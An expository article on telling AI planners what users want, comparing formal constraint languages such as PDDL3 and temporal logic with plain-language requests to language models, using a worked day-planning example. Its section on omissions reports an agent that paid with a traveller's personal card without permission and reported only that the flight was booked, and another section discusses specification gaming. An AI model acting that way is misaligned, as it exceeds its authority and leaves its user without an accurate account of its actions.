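# Formal constraints and plain language as ways of telling an AI planner what you want

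## What a planner is told and how its plans are judged

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program takes a description of the current situation and the desired one, and returns a sequence of actions leading from the first to the second. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Define* that these techniques determine which steps to take, but not how to perform each one. Engineers use them in robotics, logistics and manufacturing. They have mostly remained tools for experts because the user must describe the problem in a formal language, a notation with a fixed grammar and meaning. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accept the same request in ordinary words, but the two approaches fail in different ways.

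Suppose Marta asks an assistant to arrange her day tomorrow. She has a project meeting from 10:00 to 11:00, and she wants to go for a run, have lunch and collect a parcel from the post office. She adds that the day should be "not too rushed". In *Human-Centered Planning*, Li, Kamra and colleagues (2023) compared a solver with a language model on this kind of task. They point out that a day mixes calendar entries with habits and to-dos, and that the conditions people attach to these are often vague, personal or missing. They find it hard to imagine anyone writing all of that in a constraint language.

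### The parts of a planning problem

A *state* describes the world at one moment by listing the facts that are true: Marta is at home, the parcel is at the post office, she has not eaten. An *action* changes the state. It has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. To collect the parcel, Marta must be at the post office while it is open, and afterwards she has the parcel. The *goal* is a set of acceptable end states. Marta's goal contains every state in which she has finished the meeting, the run, lunch and the errand, whatever she ate and whichever route she ran.

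A *plan* is a list of actions, π = [a₀, …, aₘ]. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) defines when a plan succeeds, following STRIPS, a formalism from 1971. Execution starts in the initial state s₀. The preconditions of each action aᵢ must be true in state sᵢ, the effects of aᵢ turn sᵢ into sᵢ₊₁, and the final state sₘ₊₁ must be a goal state.

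In Marta's case the actions are clear and only their times are undecided, so planning becomes scheduling. Li and colleagues therefore treat a plan as an agenda, a list of events with start and end times. Their notation allows conditions on clock times ("starts at 9am"), durations ("<90 minutes") and order ("after lunch").

All of these are *constraints*, conditions that narrow the choice of plans. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) defines a constraint as a function c that assigns 1 to each possible output that satisfies it and 0 to every other output. The *specification* is the whole statement of what the plan must achieve and respect, whether it is written in logic or in plain language.

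### From the wish to the verdict

Five steps lead from Marta's wish to her opinion of the finished plan, and meaning can be lost at each one. She forms an intention, she states it, a person or a program interprets the statement, a planner searches for a plan that fits, and she looks at the result.

Users have to specify more for a modern AI system than for conventional software. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) explains that users of conventional software pick an operation, such as deleting a word, whereas users of a modern AI system describe an outcome and leave the operations to the system. For example, the request "Write me a TODO app" leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. The difficulty of describing the outcome completely and correctly is called the *specification problem*.

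Long and Chilton (2026) observe in *SPEAR* that people may not know exactly what they want until they see what a system produces. They imagine a traveller at Columbia University who asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The booking agent asks whether a flight from LaGuardia to Reagan National would do, if it costs under $400 and leaves between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The traveller then adds that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. The original request did not include that condition, and the traveller may not have thought of it before the agent asked.

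Interpretation and search fail differently, though the user may see only a bad result. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes misunderstanding a task from making mistakes in carrying it out. An assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task, while one that gives the wrong dose of a medicine may have understood the task but made a mistake in execution. Marta's planner would be misreading her request if it took "not too rushed" as permission to drop the errand, and making an execution error if it put her meeting at 10:30.

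Users need evidence to judge a plan. Long and Chilton contrast the message "Your flight is confirmed", which shows only that a booking exists, with one that includes the price and the fact that the flight lands 30 minutes after the user's deadline.

Wagner and colleagues put this sequence in terms of information theory. Let Y be the day Marta pictures, T the task (which fixes all the days she would accept), U the words she types and Ŷ the plan that comes back. If each depends only on the one before it, then

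I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about her picture before she types anything, and I(Y; U), for example, is the part of that uncertainty that her words remove. Later steps cannot restore information lost at an earlier one. Some of the loss is harmless, since the step from Y to T discards only details she does not care about. The inequality also assumes that her words are the planner's only source of information about her. If the planner can also use a calendar, a record of earlier days or a question back to her, the bound need not hold.

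### Three routes from request to plan

A *symbolic planner* is a program that searches for a plan satisfying a formal specification. For scheduling problems, it is usually called a *solver*. A common input notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The user writes one file defining the types of object, the predicates (such as "is at") and the actions, and another giving the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Whoever writes the files must do all the interpreting before the program starts. Marta's meeting is easy to encode, but "not too rushed" can't be encoded until somebody decides that it means, say, at least fifteen minutes between any two items. Lee and colleagues consider such tools often inaccessible to end users, who tend to have partial expectations and want to relax or reorder their rules as they go.

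A *language-model planner* is a large language model that writes a plan directly from the text of a request, which Huang and colleagues call "LLM-as-Planner". Given Marta's message, it writes an agenda. The model interprets the message and searches for a plan at the same time, as it generates text, and it need not produce an intermediate statement with a fixed meaning that she could check for misreadings. The agenda is also not guaranteed to follow her message. Lee and colleagues compare the conditions in a prompt to preferences, because they influence the output without binding it.

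The two can also be combined, with a language model translating the plain request into a formal specification and a solver doing the planning. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) describes the model as an interface between natural language and the languages that symbolic planners can use. Huang and colleagues call this "LLM-as-Formalizer", as do Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*. Marta can still use ordinary words, and there is a formal specification for anyone able to read it. However, the solver's guarantee doesn't cover the translation. If the model mistakenly writes that lunch must end before 10:00, the solver will return a plan that meets that requirement and report success.

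### Strict or flexible, said or unsaid

A *hard constraint* is a requirement whose violation makes a plan unacceptable. A *soft constraint* is a preference that makes a plan better or worse without ruling it out. In Lee and colleagues' example of a manager drawing up shifts, the rule that a worker can take only one shift at a time is a hard constraint, and the preference for two consecutive days off is a soft one. Another of their soft constraints, "keep a relaxing pace", is very close to Marta's. Planning systems often handle soft constraints by satisfying as many as they can, or by assigning a penalty to each violation and minimising the total. The yes-or-no function of Wagner and colleagues suits hard constraints better, because "not too rushed" comes in degrees and turning it into a 0 or a 1 requires a cut-off that Marta never gave.

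Strictness is a separate matter from whether the user stated the requirement. Marta did say "not too rushed", which is soft. She did not say that the post office must be open when she gets there, and that is as hard as anything in her message. Requirements of this unspoken kind are *implicit*. Wagner and colleagues build them into the definition of a task, which consists of the space M of possible outputs, a set C_exp of explicit constraints and a set C_imp of implicit ones. The acceptable outputs are

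⟦T⟧ = { y ∈ M : c(y) = 1 for every c in C_exp ∪ C_imp }.

The two sets count equally. A plan that breaks an implicit constraint has failed, even if it does everything the user wrote.

Asking the user may not reveal C_imp. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, tells the model to attend to "background desiderata", standards that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. For example, a programmer who wants a bug fixed probably wants the fix in the same programming language, but is unlikely to think of mentioning it. A planner can also infer too much. The same document says requests should be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally", and its example of interpreting too liberally is making substantive edits to an essay's content when the user wanted it to flow better.

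### What an omission can mean

Marta gave no time for her run. Leaving a detail open like this is *underspecification*, and Wagner and colleagues distinguish several reasons for it. She may have a time in mind and expect the planner to infer it, because her calendar shows that she always runs before breakfast. She may be delegating the choice because she has formed no view and trusts the planner to choose sensibly, though a run at three in the morning would still be wrong. She may have a preference that she will discover only when she sees a plan that puts the run right after lunch. Or she may not care at all when she runs.

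If Marta is indifferent, every choice is acceptable. Under any other reading the planner can choose wrongly, and the words she typed are the same in each case. This ambiguity is awkward because each reading calls for a different response. If she expects the planner to infer what she wants, her calendar may settle it. If she has not yet discovered her preference, she needs a draft to react to, because she could not usefully answer a question in advance. If she is indifferent, a question wastes her time.

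Delegation also has limits that the user may never have stated. Long and Chilton describe an agent told to book a conference flight. It finds that the company payment account has expired, uses the traveller's saved personal card instead, and reports only that the flight is booked. The traveller had authorised a booking, and the agent took this as permission to choose who pays.

A solver always treats a missing constraint in a formal specification as indifference. If nobody enters a time for the run, the solver may schedule it at any time, whatever the reason for the omission. Much of the brevity of ordinary language comes from listeners who can infer what the speaker left out. But Wagner and colleagues also prove that once a task requires enough detail, ordinary language can no longer be the shorter way to state it.

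### Correctness, coverage and satisfaction

*Correctness* is how well a plan satisfies the user's stated requirements. *Coverage* is the share of the user's actual requirements, stated or not, that the planner takes into account. *User satisfaction* is users' opinion of a plan or system, measured by vote or questionnaire. A plan can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose someone enters Marta's request into a solver, with fifteen-minute gaps standing in for "not too rushed" and an instruction to finish everything as early as possible. The solver returns this agenda:

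| Time | Item |
|---|---|
| 07:45–08:15 | Post office |
| 08:30–09:00 | Lunch |
| 09:15–09:45 | Run |
| 10:00–11:00 | Project meeting |

Marta stated five requirements: the meeting at its set time, the run, lunch, the errand and an unhurried pace. The plan meets all five, if the fifteen-minute gap counts as unhurried. She left out three others: the post office opens at 9:00, lunch should be around midday, and she needs time to shower between the run and the meeting. Nobody entered these, so coverage is five out of eight, and Marta votes against the plan.

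A language model might instead write an agenda with the run at 7:30, the meeting at 10:30, lunch at 12:30 and the post office at 14:00. Coverage is eight out of eight because the plan allows for everything Marta cares about, but correctness falls to four out of five because the meeting is half an hour late. Marta may well approve this plan and not notice the mistake until a colleague calls at 10:05.

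The measures also require different evidence. A program can check correctness once the stated requirements are in formal terms. Checking coverage requires a list of what the user left unsaid, which somebody has to guess. Li and colleagues wrote down commonsense expectations, such as that breakfast ends before 11 a.m. and takes less than an hour, and counted violations separately from correctness and users' feedback. They do not treat these expectations as hard constraints, noting that an evening language class is uncommon but may still be acceptable. Their narrower "event coverage" is the percentage of listed events that appear in the plan, so it is a measure of correctness.

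The solver's agenda for Marta resembles the behaviour described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Choosing a specification is therefore a question of AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend. A better solver would not have helped Marta. Krakovna and colleagues argue that stating the intention correctly can matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may satisfy a slightly wrong specification with an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed.

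## What formal constraint languages express and what they guarantee

Most of Marta's requirements concern clock times, and if they all did, a program could decide almost instantly whether any schedule suits her. But the errand also involves a parcel and an office with opening hours, and some of her wishes concern the order of events. Simple temporal networks handle times, PDDL adds places and objects, and linear temporal logic describes how a whole sequence of events may unfold. Programs generally take longer to solve problems written in the richer notations.

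### Simple temporal networks

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, turned the start and the end of each event into variables, which they called time points. In a *simple temporal network*, every constraint limits the difference between two time points:

xⱼ − xᵢ ≤ w

The time point x₀ stands for midnight and has the value 0, so a clock time is also a difference from x₀. Negating both sides turns a lower limit into an upper limit. If lunch starts at S and ends at E, "at least 60 minutes" means E − S ≥ 60, which is the same as S − E ≤ −60.

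Suppose Marta wants lunch to start at 12:00 or later, end by 12:45 and last at least an hour. In minutes after midnight, her three wishes are:

| Wish | Inequality | Arrow in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ends by 12:45 | E − x₀ ≤ 765 | from x₀ to E, length 765 |
| Lasts at least 60 minutes | S − E ≤ −60 | from E to S, length −60 |
| Starts at 12:00 or later | x₀ − S ≤ −720 | from S to x₀, length −720 |

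The arrows make up the *distance graph*. Here they form a loop from midnight back to midnight, with a total length of 765 − 60 − 720 = −15. Adding the three inequalities cancels every time point and leaves 0 ≤ −15, which is impossible, so no schedule exists. The 15 is the number of minutes by which Marta's request exceeds her lunch break.

Dechter and colleagues state the general theorem, which they credit to earlier work, that a simple temporal network has a schedule if and only if its distance graph contains no negative cycle. If there is no negative cycle, the shortest-path distances from midnight form a valid schedule in which every time point is as late as it can be. Negating the shortest-path distances back to midnight gives the earliest schedule.

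If Marta moves her deadline to 13:30, the loop adds up to +30 and lunch fits. The shortest path from midnight to S now goes through E and has length 810 − 60 = 750, so lunch must start by 12:30. It can't end before 13:00. Lunch can't both start at 12:30 and end at 13:00, because it would then last only half an hour. But a program can choose any start between 12:00 and 12:30, work out which end times are still possible, and carry on. Dechter and colleagues proved that it will never have to undo a choice made this way.

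Finding a schedule, or showing that none exists, is fast. *Models and algorithms for simple disjunctive temporal problems* (2023) names Bellman-Ford, a textbook shortest-path algorithm, as one of the simplest ways to detect negative cycles. According to *On Restricted Disjunctive Temporal Problems* (2018), an algorithm can return either the earliest schedule or a negative cycle in time proportional to the number of time points multiplied by the number of constraints. The cycle is a certificate that no schedule exists, and anyone can check it by adding up a few numbers, as above, without trusting the program that found it.

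The difficulty comes from the fact that Marta can't run and eat lunch at the same time, a requirement so obvious that she wouldn't mention it. If each takes 30 minutes, lunch must start at least 30 minutes after the run starts, or at least 30 minutes before. The network can express either condition as an inequality, but it can't express a choice between them, because all its inequalities must hold together. The program therefore has to use *backtracking search*, choosing an order for each pair of items, testing the resulting network for negative cycles, and going back to try another order if it finds one. Marta's four items form six pairs, which gives 64 combinations of orders. Ten items form 45 pairs, which gives about 35 trillion.

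A good search discards most of those early, since many are circular (the run before lunch, lunch before the errand, the errand before the run). But Dechter and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard even with two alternatives per constraint, so no known method stays fast in the worst case.

Li and colleagues built the solver in their day-planning study along these lines. It runs Bellman-Ford twice to find the earliest and latest time for each event. It then places events one by one, starting with the one with the least room left, and backtracks when it cannot place an event. After one second it stops and returns the best agenda it has found, which may leave some events out.

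### PDDL, trajectory constraints and preferences

A temporal network contains no facts about the world apart from times. In PDDL, an action's preconditions and effects can refer to such facts, and Marta's errand could look like this:

```
(:action collect
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?o - office)
  :precondition (and (marta-at ?o) (parcel-at ?p ?o) (open ?o))
  :effect (and (has ?p) (not (parcel-at ?p ?o))))
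```

The names with question marks are slots that the planner fills with particular objects. Marta's goal could be `(and (has parcel1) (done run) (done lunch) (done meeting))`.

A goal of this kind does not restrict what happens on the way. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the language with *trajectory constraints*, which apply to the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. Some of the operators are:

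| Operator | Condition on the plan |
|---|---|
| `(always φ)` | φ is true in every state |
| `(sometime φ)` | φ is true in at least one state |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | φ is true during one unbroken stretch at most |
| `(within t φ)` | φ is true at some point no later than time t |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state |
| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or within t |

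If Marta wants to run before she eats, the modeller adds `(sometime-before (done lunch) (done run))`. A plan that breaks this constraint is invalid, just like a plan that doesn't reach the goal.

PDDL3 also has a notation for soft constraints. Gerevini and Long designed it for the fifth International Planning Competition. The modeller gives the soft constraint a name and then uses that name in a formula for the plan's cost:

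```
(preference one-trip (at-most-once (in-town marta)))

(:metric minimize (+ (total-time) (* 5 (is-violated one-trip))))
```

`is-violated` counts how many preferences with a given name the plan fails to satisfy. If time is in minutes, going into town twice is penalized as much as five extra minutes, so the best plan includes a second trip whenever it saves more than five minutes.

Gerevini and Long give an example with three preferences weighted 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks the first and third has a penalty of 11, so it is worse than a plan that breaks the second and third, which has a penalty of 6. The penalty can also depend on fine details of notation. In another of their examples, the preference is for tourists to visit Paris. If the modeller writes one preference that every tourist visits, the penalty is 1 whether one tourist misses Paris or twelve do. If the modeller puts "for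 every tourist" outside the preference instead of inside it, each tourist who misses Paris adds 1 to the penalty.

A preference in PDDL3 is either satisfied or not. If "not too rushed" means at least fifteen minutes between items, a gap of fourteen minutes incurs the same penalty as no gap. The modeller can approximate degrees of satisfaction by splitting one wish into several preferences. In a shopping problem from the competition, Gerevini and Long want a depot to hold as much of each product as possible, so they write three preferences with weights of 12, 10 and 8. The penalty is 30 for an empty depot and falls to 12, 10, 8 and then 0 as the stock rises through four levels. Marta's gaps could have separate penalties for falling below five, ten and fifteen minutes, but somebody would have to choose the numbers.

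Weights are awkward if one requirement must always come before another. Suppose Marta would never give up the errand merely to finish earlier. As Gerevini and Long point out, its penalty must then be larger than any saving the planner could make elsewhere, and the modeller may have no way of working out how large that is. They suggest squeezing the other cost into a fixed range. Let V be 1 if the plan omits the errand and 0 if it doesn't, let T be the plan's total time, and minimise

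V + (1 − 1/T).

For any T of at least one minute, the part in brackets is between 0 and 1. Every plan with the errand therefore has a penalty below 1, and every plan without it has a penalty of 1 or more, so time only decides between plans that both include the errand or both leave it out. Several yes-or-no preferences in strict order don't need such a formula. For three of them, weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because breaking the most important adds 4 to the penalty, while breaking both of the others adds only 3.

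Few people seem to use these features. Planning.wiki, a community reference on planning languages, rates the usage of PDDL3 constraints as low and planners' support for them as medium.

### Linear temporal logic

De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, trace PDDL3's trajectory constraints back to *linear temporal logic*, or LTL. Computer scientists first used LTL to specify programs that run indefinitely, and it has since spread to planning and to business processes. Its formulas describe a *trace*, a sequence of instants with a list of what is true at each. The usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") apply within an instant, and four operators reach across instants. For traces that end, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define them as follows:

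- ○φ ("next"): there is a next instant, and φ is true there.
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later instant.
- □φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later instant.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or at some later instant, and φ is true at every instant from now up to that one.

The same paper's informal explanation of "until" swaps φ and ψ, an easy mistake to make with these operators.

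Marta needs a shower between her run and her meeting. As a formula, this is

□(run → ○(¬meeting U shower)).

In words, whenever she runs, then from the next instant on there is no meeting until she has showered. Take a short plan with four instants:

| Instant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | run | breakfast | shower | meeting |

The □ requires the part in brackets to be true at every instant. At instants 1, 2 and 3 there is no run, so the "if … then" is automatically true. At instant 0 there is a run, so "¬meeting U shower" must be true at instant 1. There is no meeting at instant 1, which is the only instant to check before the shower at instant 2, so the plan satisfies the formula.

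The solver's agenda in the previous section was post office, lunch, run, meeting. The run is at instant 2, so the "until" must be true at instant 3, the last one. No shower occurs then and no instant follows, so the agenda fails. If someone had entered this formula, the solver would have had to look for another plan. A program can run the same check on any plan, whoever wrote it, and model checkers extend the check to all possible behaviours of a system.

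The weaker formula □(run → ◇shower) allows a day on which Marta runs, goes to her meeting and showers afterwards, though the formula would also look reasonable to many readers.

De Giacomo and colleagues list 18 common rule patterns from DECLARE, a framework for describing business processes. "Response" means that every a has a b after it. "Precedence" means that b cannot happen before a has happened. The PDDL3 example used `sometime-before` to express a precedence rule, that lunch cannot happen before the run. LTL can also state rules that PDDL3 can't, because PDDL3 has neither "next" nor "until". Gerevini and Long left out "next" deliberately, because parts of a PDDL plan can run in parallel and the next change of state may have nothing to do with the rule. PDDL3 has clock times instead, whereas "next" in LTL means the following instant, whether that is a minute or a day away.

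Some formulas can be satisfied only on a trace that never ends. Suppose Marta wants at least one coffee, a walk after every coffee, a coffee after every walk, and never both at once. On an endless trace, she can satisfy this by alternating forever. No plan for a day can satisfy it, because the last coffee or walk would have nothing after it. De Giacomo and colleagues, who use a formula of exactly this form, found that earlier authors had often treated finite and endless traces as interchangeable, which is correct for 17 of the 18 DECLARE patterns.

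LTL also can't express some constraints, such as a requirement that a sequence have an even number of steps. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a larger logic that can express this one with essentially no extra computation.

De Giacomo and Vardi show how to write a whole planning problem as a single formula, by expressing the initial state, each action's preconditions and effects, and the goal in LTL and joining them with "and". A plan exists if and only if some trace makes this formula true. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete, as planning itself is, and computer scientists believe such problems are even harder than the scheduling problem with "or". If events outside the planner's control matter, for instance if Marta's meeting may overrun, she needs a strategy that satisfies the formula however long the meeting lasts. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) gives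 a method that always finds such a strategy if one exists. It also proves that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential.

### Soundness, completeness and optimality

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns satisfies the specification. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. It is *optimal* if the plan it returns scores at least as well as any other valid plan on the stated measure, such as the number of steps or the total penalty. A *satisficing* planner accepts any valid plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that language models, unlike classical planners, guarantee neither soundness nor completeness.

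If a complete planner examines every possibility and stops without a plan, it has proved that none exists. A planner that runs out of time has proved nothing. The guarantees therefore depend on the kind of planner and on whether it may finish:

| Planner | Every returned plan valid | Finds a plan if one exists | Can prove that none exists | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths on a simple temporal network | yes | yes | yes, with a negative cycle | yes, for earliest finish |
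| Exhaustive backtracking over event orders | yes | yes | yes, by trying everything | yes, if it compares all schedules |
| The same search with a time limit | yes | no | only if it finishes in time | only if it finishes in time |
| Complete satisficing PDDL planner | yes | yes, given time and memory | yes, given time and memory | no |
| Complete optimal PDDL planner | yes | yes, given time and memory | yes, given time and memory | yes |
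| Language model | no | no | no | no |
| Language model whose plans a validator checks | yes | no | no | no |

A planner's completeness guarantee depends on having enough time and memory, so a planner with the guarantee can still find fewer plans before a deadline than a model without one. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new tasks in PDDL and allowed each classical planner 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same PDDL files and generating its plans directly, solved 245. The classical planners used far less computation, typically solving a task within seconds on a single processor core.

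Those 245 plans were also certain to be valid, because Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, a program that executes a plan step by step against the PDDL files, and discarded any that failed. Filtering plans this way makes a planner without guarantees sound, but it requires a formal specification.

No validator can supply the other guarantees. A language model's failure to find a plan is no evidence that none exists, and a valid plan may be much longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, and they know of no method that generates plans purely with a language model and guarantees the best one. But computing an optimal plan can take hours. *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (Favier, La and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by users such as first responders, who need a plan in minutes.

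A proof that no plan exists is useful because people do ask for impossible things. In one of Huang and colleagues' block puzzles, the goal is to put a blue block on a red one, but no stack may ever be more than one block high. A complete planner can prove that this puzzle has no solution. The language models in their study sometimes invented plans for unsolvable problems.

### What the guarantees depend on

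Every guarantee in the table applies only to the formula and world model given to the planner, so none of them ensures that the formula expresses what the user meant, even when an expert writes it by hand.

Li and colleagues show an agenda in which their solver scheduled lunch at 8:30 and dinner at 10:30 in the morning. The input set a latest time for each meal but no earliest time, and the solver's objective was to finish the day's last event as early as possible, so it moved everything earlier. A proof that the agenda was optimal would only have shown that the last event could not end any sooner under those constraints.

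That agenda also departs from the input by allotting 30 minutes to a meditation limited to less than 15, although Li and colleagues describe the agenda as satisfying every constraint. Their solver can override a user's limits to resolve inconsistent requests. It adds constraints to the network one at a time. If a new constraint creates a negative cycle, the solver loosens it by 15 minutes, up to 16 times, and drops it if the conflict remains.

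For Marta's impossible lunch, the result would depend on which constraint came last. If it was the deadline, lunch would run from 12:00 to 13:00. If it was the start time, lunch would begin at 11:45, and if it was the duration, lunch would last 45 minutes. Marta probably has a preference about which constraint to loosen, but the order in which a program reads them doesn't indicate it. The resulting plan is guaranteed to satisfy only the loosened list of constraints.

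The same caution applies to a proof that no plan exists. The negative cycle proves that no hour-long lunch fits between 12:00 and 12:45, but Marta may still be able to have a lunch she would be happy with. Favier and colleagues, whose system lets users add constraints to a planning problem in plain language, warn that an added constraint can make the problem unsolvable.

Even specialists can write a formula that doesn't mean what they intended. De Giacomo and colleagues found that only one DECLARE pattern changes its meaning on finite traces. The pattern was supposed to stop two tasks from following each other directly. Its formula uses "next", which is false at the last instant because nothing comes after it, so the formula also forbids one of the two tasks from being the last in the process. A planner given the formula would enforce this extra rule. De Giacomo and colleagues report that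 no paper on DECLARE had mentioned the rule in its informal description of the pattern.

The model of the world can also be wrong because it leaves something out, which is harder to notice. When De Giacomo and Vardi write a planning problem in LTL, they include a *frame axiom*, under which anything not listed among an action's effects stays the same. Without it, the model would allow Marta's parcel to disappear while she ate lunch. But the axiom also applies to effects that were left out by mistake. If the listed effects of "run" don't include any change in whether Marta is presentable, then in the model she is as presentable after her run as she was before. The planner can send her straight into the meeting, and the plan will pass validation because the validator uses the same model.

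A formula can also refer only to what the model contains. Marta's files have no predicate for "relaxing", so the word needs a substitute such as the number of trips, as "not too rushed" did.

Constraint languages can lack the vocabulary for precise rules too. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a red block stands on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them. The task is to swap the red and blue blocks, which takes four actions. They then add a rule that the planner must move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one, and the shortest plan they show has six actions. This rule is easy to understand and check by eye, but Huang and colleagues note that PDDL3's constraint syntax can't express it, because the syntax describes states and the rule is about actions. The syntax also can't express rules about states if they need predicates that the PDDL files don't define. Favier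 and colleagues ran into this second limit when they translated users' wishes into PDDL3.

The modeller can get round this by changing the model. In the blocks example, the modeller adds a new fact, "the yellow block is due to move", makes it an effect of moving the red block, and rewrites the preconditions of the other actions so that none of them can happen while it is true. One short sentence from the user then requires edits throughout the domain file, and each edit can introduce an error.

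## The cost of stating requirements exactly

Marta's shower rule, □(run → ○(¬meeting U shower)), fits on one line, but someone has to write it and someone has to check that it means what she wants. Researchers have found that even specialists often fail at these two tasks.

### Writing and reading temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed, although some of the listeners knew the logic.

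In the first of four rounds, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, and the study's researchers kept those that produced the most informative mistakes. Three more groups then answered a selection of these questions: 57 students from the following year's course, 29 researchers who had met linear temporal logic (LTL) before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most of the 29 researchers worked in formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of computer systems. The questions were about simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether given traces satisfied a formula.

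| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when translating English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without its □, Marta's rule becomes run → ○(¬meeting U shower), which applies only to the first instant of the day. If she has breakfast before her run, there is no run at the first instant, so the formula is automatically true and a planner may send her straight from the run to the meeting. The shorter formula is grammatical and gives the right answer on any day that begins with her only run, so a test on such a day would not expose the mistake.

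Another frequent mistake concerned things that should happen exactly once. Suppose Marta wants to go into town once, and someone writes

◇(town ∧ ○□¬town).

This formula means that she is in town at some point and never after that instant. A day with three trips satisfies it, because the third trip fits the description and the formula allows earlier ones. If each trip takes one instant and her day doesn't end in town, a correct version is ¬town U (town ∧ ○□¬town), which also requires her to be out of town until the trip. Seventeen participants, including two formal-methods researchers, wrote formulas with this kind of gap. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

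Some of the errors came from ambiguous English. One question used the phrase "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later. Some students wrote a formula in which the light is off first and then comes on, which is an equally reasonable reading. In the 57-student round, 18 of the 285 formulas were correct under a reading the researchers had not intended, so the 47% figure slightly overstates the students' trouble with the logic. The participants also couldn't test their formulas with a solver, which might have helped them catch some mistakes.

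A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 more answers. The error rates were:

| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a course about LTL and planning, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
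| 24 researchers, mostly from a symposium on finite-trace logics | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students who had only a textbook to learn from | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same class, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The researchers had 15 minutes during a conference to answer a random subset of the questions, whereas the students on the planning course did theirs as homework, so these figures don't show that the researchers knew less. But within every group, writing a formula was the hardest task and judging a single trace was the easiest.

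The beginners made one mistake that had not turned up in the earlier surveys. Asked to write that the red light can't stay on for three states in a row, they chained "next" operators (○) together in eleven answers. Marta never wants three meetings in a row, and the same mistake would give her □¬○○○meeting. But ○○○ refers only to the instant three steps ahead, so this formula bans every meeting from the fourth instant of the day onwards and still allows meetings at the first three. She needs □¬(meeting ∧ ○meeting ∧ ○○meeting).

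Choosing a formula from a list doesn't remove these confusions. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that sets multiple-choice questions. Its roughly 254 users answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. Misunderstandings about "always" were again the most common, at 29% of the wrong answers. The tutor bases its wrong options on known misconceptions and concentrates on each user's weaknesses, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often people err in ordinary work. A later attempt to make the logic easier to learn, *Tempus fugit* (2026), presents it as a game.

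All these figures are for temporal logic, and other notations have different difficulties. The limits on Marta's lunch in the previous section were plain inequalities with no nested operators, so there was less to misread. None of these surveys included writing a PDDL domain.

### Judging every plan that a formula allows

Even if an expert or a language model writes the formula, Marta still has to decide whether to accept it. That is harder than judging one plan, because the formula may allow thousands of plans and she needs every one to be acceptable.

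In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, which adds time windows and numerical limits to LTL. With time in minutes after midnight, □[600,660] meeting means that Marta is in her meeting throughout the hour from 10:00 to 11:00. The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal-methods research groups, and 13 were familiar with formal methods. They saw a specification for the blue team's plans and the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag, in which blue had to fetch a flag without running into a red player. They chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it.

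Each participant judged 30 specifications and earned a bonus for correct answers. Average accuracy was 45%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50% on average.

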